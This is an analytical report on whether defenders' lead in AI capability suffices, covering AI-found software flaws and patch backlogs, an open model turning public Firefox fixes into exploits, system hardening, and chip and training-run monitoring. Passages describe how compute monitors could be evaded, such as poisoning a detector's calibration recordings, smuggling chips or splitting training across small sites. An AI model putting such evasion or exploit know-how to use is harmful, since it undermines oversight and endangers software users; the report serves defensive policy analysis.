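The two estimates are closer than they look. Epoch AI counted back from October, so its gap grows every day that nobody publishes a better open model. If it had counted back from GLM-5.3's release, as AISI would have, the gap would be between four and six months. Both estimates measure the lag, the time since the closed models passed GLM-5.3's level. GLM-5.3 is still five points below Mythos Preview on the index, so although the head start had nearly ended for building browser exploits, it had not ended for everything Mythos Preview could do.

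If effort doubles every four months, a gap of four to seven months gives an effort ratio of 2 to 3.4. In the zero-day model with 100 flaws, even a ratio of 3.4 keeps expected zero-days within the limit of 0.1 only if the attacker is strong enough to find about 30 or more of the flaws. Attackers in 2026 were probably weaker than that, since the seven models in the Windows test together found only about a quarter of the flaws that Microsoft later fixed. By this rough estimate, the 2026 lead was enough to reduce the number of zero-days but far too small to eliminate them.

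Price also matters, since a side's effort depends on how many copies of a model it can run. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI put the cost at $15.17 per task for Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2, so the same budget buys about two and a half times as many attempts with the open model. Defenders can run the cheaper model too, and it mostly lowers the price of work that both sides could already do.

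### What defenders found and what they fixed

By May 22, about six weeks after the launch, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws published by 21 notable organizations was 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. The security company Palo Alto Networks claimed that frontier models had done a year's worth of its usual testing in under three weeks.

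It is harder to establish how much of this was due to the better model. Glasswing came with up to $100 million in free usage, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The volunteers who maintain curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had already run several AI scanners on their code, and Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, flatly denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Epoch AI's view is that Mythos Preview was very good at finding them, perhaps as good as an elite human researcher, but that earlier models were already good.

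Repairs went much more slowly. Anthropic wrote in its May update that the limit on progress was now verifying, disclosing and patching flaws, rather than finding them. A message on the Openwall (2026) security mailing list that week gave the first public numbers. Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects, whose code is public and often depends on volunteers, and knew of 97 repairs. Schneier found it odd that almost none of the flaws had been patched, and complained that Anthropic would not release the details.

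Anthropic later opened a public ledger of its findings, which the security company VulnCheck has been checking. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings in November, of which the ledger marked 217 as fixed. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that another 4,866 had gone to maintainers. VulnCheck's previous count, in September, had 202 fixed and 2,096 reported. In about two months, the number of reports waiting with maintainers more than doubled, and the number marked fixed rose by 15.

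The ledger probably makes the head start look worse than it was. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German check of VulnCheck's figures, points out that outsiders can measure only the open-source part of the program. If Microsoft or Cisco finds a flaw in its own product and quietly repairs it, the ledger doesn't record it. The counts differ even for open-source code. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives 629 confirmed repairs out of 5,087 flaws in 680 projects, which is still only 12 percent. The ledger already listed 5,087 flaws as disclosed on November 2, so the difference seems to come from what each source counts as fixed.

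### Four steps from a flaw to a safe computer

To protect anyone from a flaw, defenders have to find it, fix it, ship the fix in an update and get users to install that update. They stay ahead of attackers with a given model only if

finding + fixing + shipping + installing ≤ head start

Suppose these steps take 60, 60, 14 and 30 days. The durations are made up, but they show what happens when AI speeds up only some of the steps.

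| Step | At the start | Finding 10 times faster | Finding, fixing and shipping 10 times faster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finding | 60 days | 6 days | 6 days |
| Fixing | 60 days | 60 days | 6 days |
| Shipping | 14 days | 14 days | 1.4 days |
| Installing | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| Total | 164 days | 110 days | 43.4 days |

Defenders had a head start of about 143 days between Mythos Preview's announcement and the release of GLM-5.3's weights. That would have been too short for defenders who needed 164 days, but would have left a month to spare for those who needed 110. Even a model that found every flaw instantly would leave 104 days of other work, so no improvement in finding flaws would be enough if the head start were shorter than that.

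Better AI has shortened the time needed to find vulnerabilities more than the time needed for any other step. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) cites scores on the CyberGym benchmark, which rose from under 20 percent at the beginning of 2025 to over 85 percent in 2026. These scores somewhat overstate the progress. Epoch AI explains that CyberGym gives models a description of a known flaw and asks them to make the program crash, which is easier than finding an unknown flaw in a large body of code.

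Before developers fix a flaw, someone has to check that it is real, and in 2026 these checks fell behind. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) reports that outside reviewers had examined 5,008 candidates by August 26 and 6,376 by November 2, which is about 20 a day between those dates. At that pace, the remaining 31,590 would take more than four years. Of the candidates reviewed by November, 94.2 percent were valid. Stronger models should help reduce the backlog, because they raise fewer false alarms and can demonstrate the flaws they report.

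But maintainers don't always agree that a valid finding matters. According to VulnCheck, the curl project decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. A real mistake in the code may be harmless, for example because no attacker can reach that part of the program. Anthropic now offers free scans to open-source projects that sign up, but VulnCheck objects that this shifts the work of checking the findings from Anthropic to the maintainers.

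Repairing flaws seems to depend mostly on staff. Mozilla, which pays its engineers and controls its own code, fixed the 271 Firefox flaws, and Anthropic reports fixing more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. A volunteer who maintains a library in the evenings may get fifty reports and have time to fix two. A model can draft the repairs, but somebody who knows the code still has to make sure they don't break anything. Anthropic plans a 30-day disclosure period for serious flaws in January 2027. The finder may publish the details after such a deadline, which pushes maintainers to act but lets attackers read about any flaws that remain unfixed.

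Shipping and installing fixes depend on release schedules and on users. Sanabria (2026), in *There’s now a Cyber Weapon Index*, argued in September that ordinary criminals had little need for zero-days because years-old flaws still worked. If a company hasn't installed a fix from 2022, finding another flaw in 2026 doesn't help it much. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* relays a similar point, that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't adapt that quickly.

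### The patch gap

Fixing a flaw can also put users at risk. Open-source projects publish their code, so a security fix may be public before it reaches users. During this interval, called the patch gap, attackers can study the fix to find the flaw and exploit it against people who don't have the update yet. Until recently, this took considerable skill and time, or access to a restricted model.

In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) and their colleagues at Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could do this with Firefox's fixes. They tried to imitate an unsophisticated attacker with limited resources, and gave the model only information that was public when each version of Firefox came out. The model compromised all six versions released between September 17 and October 26, allowing an attacker to read files on a user's computer if the user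 visited a web page. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing and took less than 48 hours, and the fastest took 12 hours. Neither Z.ai nor any other company hosting the model stopped them.

The $1,000 figure leaves out preparation. The whole Firefox effort cost more than $100,000, including the offline environment the team built for testing. The attacks on the most recent versions also relied on a separate, unpublished flaw. The team reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in its October 27 release. The team expects the fix to make similar attacks harder. They also spent about $100,000 attacking Chrome, without success. They don't regard that as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger open model might succeed. They expected the weights of one such model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, to be released within days.

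A stronger model on the careful side does little to protect users between the time a fix becomes public and the time they get it. Suppose that takes seven days and an attacker needs two days to build the exploit. Users are then exposed for five days. If the attacker's AI becomes twice as fast, they are exposed for six. If the software maker instead cuts the seven days to two, users are not exposed to the original attacker and are exposed to the faster one for one day. Firefox and Chrome both ship updates every week. Ament and colleagues want them to release updates faster and keep security fixes private until they are ready to ship.

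The patch gap also partly undoes the benefit of finding flaws early. Whenever Glasswing's partners repair a flaw in public code, attackers can study the fix. A project that finds ten times as many flaws but still releases on its old schedule may be less safe for a while, at least against attackers who couldn't have found the flaws themselves.

### The autumn attacks

On November 24, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, 2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The agency considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and thought good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen.

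The rise began just after Z.ai published GLM-5.3, which fits the idea that the head start had run out but doesn't prove it, since some of the attackers were using closed models. The agency's description also sounds more like what Saxe had expected from GLM-5.3's predecessor, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, than like a wave of zero-days. Saxe argued that most of the criminal economy isn't limited by any single task, so it would take a private AI agent that helps with many ordinary tasks to change it. Glasswing's search for unknown flaws offers little protection against such an agent.

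The number of known flaws has also jumped. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports more than 100,000 by mid-November, over twice the total for all of 2025, and VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 percent, so the number of exploited flaws has risen from 700 or fewer to roughly 1,400. Of the 442 flaws credited to Anthropic that VulnCheck tracks, attackers have used two, compared with the six expected at the general rate. Perhaps defenders fixed these flaws in time, or perhaps attackers had no interest in them.

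### Was the danger overstated?

A few weeks before "Black October", as some people called the month's run of serious disclosures, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that the warnings about Mythos were wrong. If its weights had leaked in April, Lambert wrote, the world would have been more or less fine. GLM-5.3 had reached the same level, its weights had been public for over a month, and there was little public evidence that much had changed. Lambert expected the existing rise in security incidents to speed up, but did not expect a sudden jump in risk. Lambert considered some warnings exaggerated, including a podcast host's prediction of "an actual disaster" if criminals got hold of the model.

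Lambert (2026) revisited this argument on October 30 in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* Lambert largely stood by it, but was nervous about it and admitted to not being a cybersecurity expert. Lambert was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for what looked like an expensive, forced change in how the whole industry handles software, but still thought it suited people who, like Lambert, had already expected a difficult period. The trouble had so far been limited to companies that run large digital products, and public infrastructure had not gone down. Lambert also noted that the Firefox exploit was only one step in an attack, since a criminal would still have to get people to visit the page. A huge theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance was in the news that week, but Lambert thought the cryptocurrency industry had been hacked too often to be a good indicator.

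Lambert is probably right that the most alarming predictions have not come true. The comparison with April is weaker, because GLM-5.3 arrived after defenders had spent almost five months searching for flaws with Mythos Preview, and after Mozilla and others had fixed what they found. A quiet September doesn't show what would have happened if attackers had got the model on the same day as defenders. It is also unclear how the head start could have prevented so much harm when open-source projects had fixed at most an eighth of the flaws reported to them. The most likely explanation seems to be that large companies' own repairs, which outsiders can't count, prevented much of the harm, and that many attackers were slow to adopt the new tools because the old ones still worked.

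### Offense dominance or a passing phase?

Part of the problem should be temporary. Decades of old code contain flaws that people missed, and AI is now finding them all at once. If that stock is finite and repairs hold, defenders eventually work through it, as in the finite-flaws model. Lambert expects new discoveries to level off, though not soon. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, which suggests that well-searched code can get close to that point. Most code is far from it. Anthropic's ledger grew by almost 12,000 findings between September and November, and in the Windows test different models mostly found different flaws.

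The patch gap will not close on its own, because programmers keep writing new code and attackers can study every published fix. Offense currently has the advantage. Once the preparation is done, an attacker can target a browser with 200 million users in two days for $1,000. But this advantage comes from how software makers release updates, which they can change. Mozilla could remove most of it by shipping each fix within hours of publishing it, even if its AI were no better than the attacker's. Ament and colleagues make no claim about the overall balance in cybersecurity, and their results don't support one.

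Defenders will also get further head starts, since each new closed model will find flaws that its predecessors missed and an open model will follow some months later. If defenders can find flaws and install the fixes within that time, each round will end with most of the new flaws closed. Otherwise, the backlog will carry over into the next round. That time has been shrinking. AISI measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, and four to seven months for those it tested in 2026. Four months is enough for a browser maker that ships updates every week, but even four years would not be enough for a hospital with a scanner whose manufacturer has stopped issuing updates.

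## Hardened networks and monitored compute, where a small lead can be enough

Most defenders in 2026 were racing attackers to find flaws, but a defender can sometimes avoid that race. It can secure every way into its systems, so that even a stronger attacker has nothing left to find, or it can deny reckless developers the chips they need to train a stronger model. Either approach can work with a small lead in AI, or none. The hard part of the first is rewriting software, and the hard part of the second is tracking chips and enforcing rules.

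### Removing whole classes of flaws

Project Glasswing's partners mostly fixed flaws one at a time. Hardening changes a system so that a whole class of flaws either cannot occur or does little harm.

Much of the world's basic software, including operating systems and browsers, is written in C and C++. A program in these languages can write past the end of the memory it has reserved. If it has room for a 200-character name and an attacker sends 300 characters, the extra 100 may overwrite neighboring data and give the attacker control. Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent this. The compiler rejects most code that could overrun its memory, and the running program checks the rest and stops if a check fails. Unless programmers switch off these protections for some part of the code, an attacker won't find a flaw of this kind, however long the search.

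Formal verification can rule out more flaws than testing, which covers only the inputs somebody tried. The developer writes an exact specification of what the program should do and a mathematical proof that the code does it for every possible input, and a computer checks the proof. The best-known verified program is seL4, the core of an operating system, whose developers finished the main proof in 2009. It has about 10,000 lines of code, while a browser has tens of millions, and proving even this small program correct took experts years. Better AI might help defenders more by writing proofs than by searching for flaws, since a finished proof still holds when attackers get better AI. But the proof depends on its specification and assumptions, so an attacker may still get in if the specification is wrong or the processor has a fault.

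Isolation and minimal privileges limit what attackers can do with the flaws that remain. Browsers run website code in a sandbox, a sealed-off process that cannot open the user's files, so an attacker who takes over that process needs another flaw to get out. Under minimal privileges, programs and employees have only the access their work requires. If a hospital's appointment system has no connection to its infusion pumps, an attacker who takes over that system cannot use it to reach the pumps.

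### The lead a hardened system needs

In the zero-day model, removing flaws barely lowers the required lead until almost none are left. Suppose the attacker works hard enough to find a tenth of all flaws, and the limit is again 0.1 expected zero-days. With 100 flaws, the defender needs a lead of 9.9. If hardening removes 70 of them, the attacker finds 3 of the remaining 30 and the defender must find 29, which still requires a lead of 9.7. The required lead is 9 with 10 flaws left and 5 with two left. With one left, the attacker has only a one-in-ten chance of finding it, which is within the limit even if the defender doesn't search at all.

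Partial hardening reduces the damage. At equal effort, going from 100 flaws to 30 cuts expected zero-days from 9 to 2.7. But a defender with a strict limit gets most of the benefit from the last part of the rewrite. This is also a form of saturation, reached by removing the ways in instead of guarding them.

Isolation lowers the required lead sooner. When new flaws kept arriving, a defender who could tolerate losing only one race in 1,000 had to search 999 times as fast as the attacker. If each attack needs a fresh flaw in each of three layers, and the races are independent, the defender can lose one race in ten at each layer, because the attacker will win all three only one time in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

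| Independent layers | Share of races the defender must win at each layer | Required lead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 99.9% | 999 (40 months) |
| 3 | 90% | 9 (13 months) |
| 6 | 68% | 2.2 (4 months) |
| 10 | 50% | 1 (0 months) |

In practice, the layers are rarely independent. If one administrator's password opens all six, or all six use the same faulty component, they protect no better than one layer.

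### An AI that repairs systems under attack

Rewriting software takes years, so an AI agent that repairs a running system during an attack would be an attractive substitute. *Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) tested such agents in 23 matches on Hack The Box, a platform for practicing hacking. In each match, two teams received identical Linux machines with security flaws. Each team ran two agents, one to repair its own machine and one to break into the other team's. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4, and each match lasted 15 minutes.

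Of the 46 teams, 25 (54.3 percent) repaired at least one flaw, and 13 (28.3 percent) got into the opponent's machine. A difference that large would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.019). But only 11 teams (23.9 percent) repaired a flaw and kept their services fully available, and only seven of those (15.2 percent of all teams) also kept the attacker out. Neither of these two rates differs significantly from the attackers' 28.3 percent.

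Balassone and colleagues see this as a counterexample to the view that AI inherently favors attackers. It is fairly weak evidence that the two sides are equal. With 46 teams, and counting only defenders who kept services available, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from 14 percentage points in favor of the defenders to 22 points in favor of the attackers. The tasks also differed in difficulty. The defending agent began with the administrator's password, while the attacking agent had only a network address, and a single repair counted as a success even if other flaws remained. Balassone and colleagues suggest that language models may be naturally better at recognizing problems than at inventing attacks, but the password could explain the same result.

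The drop from 54.3 to 23.9 percent is more informative. The defending agents often changed settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote login, and broke something that worked. A real company could test a repair before using it, but a real attacker would also have more than the contest's 15 minutes, in which attacks with several stages rarely finished. Since every agent used the same model, the contest measures the balance only at equal capability. It doesn't show what an eightfold lead would achieve, or how either side would do on a well-hardened machine, since the platform's machines are meant to be broken into.

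European law also relies more on repairing flaws than on removing whole classes of them. Most of the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act will apply from December 2027, and it will require makers of products with digital parts to assess risks, handle flaws and ship updates. Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *Certifying Ghosts*, objects that a manufacturer shows compliance once, when the product goes on sale, and again only if the product changes substantially. A product can pass with no known exploitable flaws, and an AI can find one the next week for about $100 an attempt. Mayoral-Vilches concludes that AI agents will have to defend products continuously. That may be right for most existing code, although Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, the company behind the agents in the contest. For new code, the objection is also a reason to favor memory safety and proofs, which don't lose their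 value when attackers get better at finding flaws.

### What hardening leaves open

A perfectly verified payment system will still send money to a criminal if a clerk approves the payment. Attackers can deceive staff, and this probably gets easier as their AI gets better at imitating a manager's voice or writing style, even if the software has no flaws left to find. Requiring two people to approve large payments helps but slows them down.

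Insiders already have legitimate access. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, give the example of a researcher at a US AI company who visits a rival country, where officials press them to reveal confidential ideas. Hendrycks and his coauthors also worry about employees who would publish a model's weights because they believe everyone should have them.

Attackers can also get around a hardened network through its suppliers. In the SolarWinds attack of 2020, hackers hid malicious code in an update to network-management software, and thousands of organizations installed it because it came from a company they trusted. The attack could have worked against a customer whose own code was flawless. Even a very well-built network will still carry some risk from staff, insiders and suppliers. Better AI can lower that risk somewhat, for instance by noticing unusual behavior,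 but lowering it also depends largely on deciding whom to trust with what.

### Why large training runs are hard to hide

Defenders can also try to keep reckless developers from training dangerous models at all. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialized chips, which very few companies can make (Barnett, 2026, *The Closing Window*). *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes the bottlenecks: ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need. Inspectors at a few factories could count nearly every new chip.

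Satellites can also reliably spot data centers, mostly by their cooling equipment, if they use more than about 10 megawatts, which is enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings. Hendrycks and colleagues are more optimistic, writing that satellite images can easily reveal undeclared data centers.

One proposal would treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. A seller would need a license that identifies the chips, the buyer and any planned transfers, and a buyer would report every resale or move. Officers would visit sites to compare the chips with the records, and tamper-evident cameras would show whether the chips stayed there. Owners would have to prove that they had retired any chip they declared broken or obsolete.

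The chips themselves could help limit smuggling. A chip can reply to signals from several known places, and the delays show roughly where it is. No signal travels faster than light, so if a reply comes back within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away. A smuggler can only slow the reply, and so can't make the chip seem closer than it is. Hendrycks and colleagues expect this method to place a chip within tens to hundreds of kilometers, usually enough to identify the country. They also suggest making chips that stop working without a regularly renewed digital permit. Another of their suggestions is to have chips connect only to others on an approved list, which would make it harder to assemble a large cluster from stolen ones. They expect these measures to be imperfect but to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work.

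### Coverage and enforcement

Monitoring has to cover almost every chip. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. If monitors covered 99 percent of them, 202,000 would remain, enough for two training runs with 100,000 chips each or twenty with 10,000. To leave fewer than 10,000 chips unmonitored, monitors would have to cover more than 99.95 percent. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the chips, or 78 percent, to the company that owned them, and had identified the sites of only 15 percent. It used public sources and looked only for large sites, so governments could do better. The unmonitored chips would also be hard to gather in one place if they had many owners.

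The careful side can use AI to search satellite images and shipping records, and Hendrycks and colleagues imagine AI inspectors that examine a rival's code on site and report only whether it breaks the rules. But however good the AI is, somebody still needs the legal right to enter the building and the power to impose a penalty. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, has so few resources that stopping chip smuggling has been almost impossible. The bureau could start by adding inspectors, regardless of which side has the better AI.

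### What verification could do in 2026

Inspectors who find every chip must still work out what the chips are doing, because a company may be allowed to run a model for customers but not to train a new one. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026), Kimpson tried to tell the difference using a sensor clamped around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200. Kimpson recorded the current during permitted work and while the chip sat idle, then used those recordings, with no examples of training, to fit a detector that flags anything unlike them.

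The detector flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second periods that contained training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five different ways. When short bursts of training alternated with permitted work, it caught all 188 bursts, typically within three seconds. Earlier detectors, which had learned from examples of training, did well against most disguises, but one caught only 43 percent of training under a disguise that was not in its examples.

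The detector's weak point is the recordings it learns from. When Kimpson slipped 90 seconds of training into the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold, the detector missed one kind of hidden training completely. It also raised no false alarms, so the inspector would have had no sign that anything was wrong. An inspector therefore has to control the chip during these recordings. Kimpson didn't test the detector against an operator who keeps adjusting the disguise until it works.

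The detector could be difficult to scale up. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, which is fine for one chip, but at the same rate a site with 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. An inspector could ignore single alarms and respond only when thousands of chips raise alarms at once, as they presumably would during a large training run, but nobody has shown that this works.

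*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring a whole cluster at once. The inspector records a digital fingerprint and timestamp for all data that enters or leaves the data center. If the inspector later asks, the operator must show that the declared work accounts for exactly that traffic. The method doesn't cover which work the rules should allow.

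Many other tools are less advanced. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviewed 20 mechanisms and found that those a treaty would need most are still in research and development. These include on-chip meters that count computations, proofs of what a training run did, and hardware off-switches.

### Chip-tracking law

By early December 2026, the US Congress was close to requiring location checks on exported chips but had not done so. Members introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The Semiconductor Industry Association called its tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said people from Nvidia, a member of the association, had privately told him the company could implement them (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). In July 2026,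 Senate negotiators planned to add the act and two related bills to the annual defense bill, according to a news report posted by Senator Banks's office (*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026)). On December 3, Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding a group of chip bills to the defense bill (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)). The Senate had also passed a bill in May 2026 to reward whistleblowers who report smuggling (Office of Senator Warner (2026)).

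The Chip Security Act would do only part of what Hendrycks and colleagues want. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who acknowledges having no legal training, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March. Under that version, inspections are only one of several methods the Commerce Department could choose. They would be "periodic" but would not have to be unannounced, so an owner who knew the date could hide chips beforehand. The department would have up to a year to impose the act's security requirement.

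The act also applies only to chips sent abroad, so it wouldn't affect a reckless developer that buys its chips legally in the United States. It is meant to show where a chip is and wouldn't reveal what the chip is computing. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defense of the bill, stresses that it can't be interpreted as requiring kill switches or chips that stop working in the wrong place. That probably makes the bill easier to pass, but a government that located a stolen chip would still have to physically recover it.

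### How long a training limit would last

Even perfect monitoring of large sites would become less useful as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing. Suppose a run needs R times as much as the smallest run that monitors can detect, and that the amount needed falls by a factor of g each year. The run slips below the detectable minimum after

years = log(R) / log(g)

A training run that needs 1,000 times the minimum detectable compute would drop below that minimum in about 6.3 years if the compute required falls threefold a year, and in 3 years if it falls tenfold a year.

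The current rate is probably closer to tenfold, but it is very uncertain. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gave a best guess of about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to fiftyfold. The interval is so wide partly because companies often don't reveal how much computing they used, and partly because estimates don't fully capture improvements in the later stages of training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold, from a 2024 study. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett also works, suggests a much higher rate, at which the computing needed would halve every two months.

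| Yearly fall in computing needed | Time to slip below, from 1,000 times the minimum | Time to slip below, from 10 times the minimum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2-fold (low end for Epoch AI) | 10 years | 3.3 years |
| 3-fold | 6.3 years | 2.1 years |
| 10-fold (best guess of Epoch AI) | 3 years | 1 year |
| 60-fold (MIRI) | 1.7 years | 7 months |

The right-hand column is closer to the present situation. If monitors can reliably find sites with 10,000 H100s, a run 1,000 times as large would need 10 million chips, about half of the world's frontier AI chips. Barnett's upper figure of 100,000 chips is only ten times the 10,000-chip minimum. At the best-guess rate, a run that needs 100,000 chips today would need only 10,000 in about a year, and satellites might miss a site that small. A patient developer could hide sooner by using a tenth of the chips for ten times as long.

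Bigger training runs partly offset this. The computing used for the largest runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If the computing needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, a dangerous ability that first appears this year in a run 10 times the minimum size monitors can see stays visible for one year. One that first appears next year, in a run 50 times the minimum, stays visible for 1.7 years. As long as the growth continues, each new ability would give monitors more warning than the last.

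Hidden developers might also benefit less from better algorithms. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that most of the efficiency gain between 2017 and 2023 came from two changes that help large training runs more than small ones. In one of the study's comparisons, described by Epoch AI, a modern design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one in a small run and 26 times as efficient in a run with 30 times the compute. But the conclusion about large runs relies on a very long extrapolation from small experiments. Epoch AI thinks that better data also matters a great deal, and small developers can get good data from other people's models. DistilBERT, an early language model trained to imitate the larger BERT, kept 97 percent of BERT's ability with 3 percent of the training compute. A careful developer that sells access to its best model may therefore help a hidden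 one catch up.

Barnett adds that developers may learn to spread a training run over many small sites connected by the internet. Governments could respond by monitoring smaller clusters, limiting the memory of unmonitored ones, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. They might also have to restrict research that makes training more efficient. This would be much more intrusive than counting chips, and it would become even harder if AI could do the research.

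Koopmanschap and Barten compare watching known sites, tracking new chips and finding hidden sites. They expect finding hidden sites to fail first as dangerous runs need less computing power. Tracking chips from the factory works about as well whether a dangerous run takes 100,000 chips or 1,000, although a smuggler needs to steal fewer for the smaller run. If governments tracked every new chip, they would have to search for hidden ones only once, when tracking began. The longer they wait to start, the more untracked chips there will be to find.

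### Models that already exist

Limits on training don't restrict a model that has already been published, such as GLM-5.3, or stolen. Barnett estimates the weights of the leading open models at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and notes that nobody can reliably prove that every copy of a model is gone. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI companies can protect their weights from terrorists and disloyal employees, but consider it implausible that they could keep out the most capable states without years of extreme effort.

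Running a model also takes far fewer chips than training it, and Barnett writes that a few can be enough. If eight are enough, the world's 20.2 million frontier chips could form about 2.5 million groups, each able to run a dangerous model, and inspectors would have to watch all of them. Barnett therefore considers it much easier to prevent the training of a dangerous model than to control its use afterwards.

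Chip controls could still limit the scale of an attack. If an attacker has eight chips and a defender runs the same model on 8,000, the defender has a thousandfold lead in effort, or about 40 months at a four-month doubling time. The limit on the attacker's total effort loosens over time, because the cost of running a model at a given level of performance has been falling five- to tenfold a year, as *The Price of Progress* (2025) found. Chip controls also offer little protection when an attacker needs a few good answers rather than thousands of attempts, since eight chips can provide those in an afternoon.

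## Engineered pathogens, where defenses take longer to build than attacks take to spread

A few good answers from an AI might be enough to help someone make a dangerous pathogen. After releasing it, the attacker has nothing more to do, because the pathogen copies itself in the people it infects. But defenders have to make and deliver each mask and each dose of vaccine, and persuade a person to use it.

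In *The Next Mythos Moments*, Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) contrast this with software, where they think a few weeks' lead may have been enough for companies such as Mozilla to patch their flaws using Claude Mythos Preview. Hospitals and volunteer projects need longer than that, and vaccines, stockpiles and resilient infrastructure take much longer still. A country that starts building these defenses only after AI has made biological attacks easier will be too late.

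### How quickly a response comes too late

Suppose cases double every three days. A response that begins after 30 days, or ten doublings, has to deal with about a thousand times as many cases as at the start (2^10 = 1,024). After 60 days, it has to deal with about a million times as many. By day 99, a single case would have grown into more cases than there are people in the world, so growth has to slow before then. An attacker who infects a thousand people at once instead of one gives defenders about 30 fewer days to respond.

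Patel, Milton and colleagues (2025) did a similar calculation for the United States in *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense*, a RAND study. They estimate that about 16 million "vital workers" keep critical services running. In their fast scenario, the authorities detect the outbreak quickly and impose strict controls, but cases still double every 3.43 days, as COVID-19 cases did in China's Hubei province after the Wuhan lockdown. Starting from one case, the pathogen infects half of the vital workers by day 79. They assume that a vaccine reaches the whole population 130 days after detection.

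The time defenders have depends on how many cases they can tolerate:

time available = doubling time × log2(tolerable cases / initial cases)

An outbreak that starts with one case reaches the tolerable limit of eight million after 22.9 doublings, or 79 days. The vaccine is therefore at least 51 days late, even if somebody detects the outbreak on the first day. If the attacker infects 1,000 vital workers at once, the time available falls to about 44 days and the vaccine is 86 days late. These figures are rough because the formula ignores how an outbreak slows as fewer people are left to infect.

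Defenders don't know which pathogen to expect, so they can't start on the vaccine earlier, but they could make up those 51 days by slowing the outbreak. If other measures stretched the doubling time from 3.43 days to 5.7, the pathogen would need 130 days to reach half of the vital workers, and the vaccine would arrive just in time.

### A vaccine designed in a day

Better AI would save little time by designing vaccines faster, because design is already quick. Moderna settled on the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, and US regulators authorized the vaccine in December. An AI that produced the same design instantly would have saved a few days out of eleven months.

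If cases double every three days, getting a vaccine nine days sooner means there are only an eighth as many cases when it arrives. But speeding up a step that takes two days saves at most two days. To save more, AI would have to speed up trials, manufacturing or delivery, for instance by picking candidates that are less likely to fail. Some delay looks hard to avoid, because the immune system takes weeks to respond fully to a vaccine and researchers have to watch volunteers for side effects.

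The 100 Days Mission, an international effort to shorten the whole process, aims to develop, test and supply safe and effective diagnostic tests, treatments and vaccines within 100 days (GloPID-R 2025). In January 2026, the mission's latest progress report found that the target was "not yet achievable in many areas" (Pasteur Network's *Pandemic preparedness slipping just as global risks grow* (2026)). IPPS, the secretariat that monitors the mission, reported that budget cuts and the closure of major US programs had disrupted work on all three. It also reported that outbreaks in 2025, including mpox, Ebola and measles, revealed persistent weaknesses in early detection, coordination and access.

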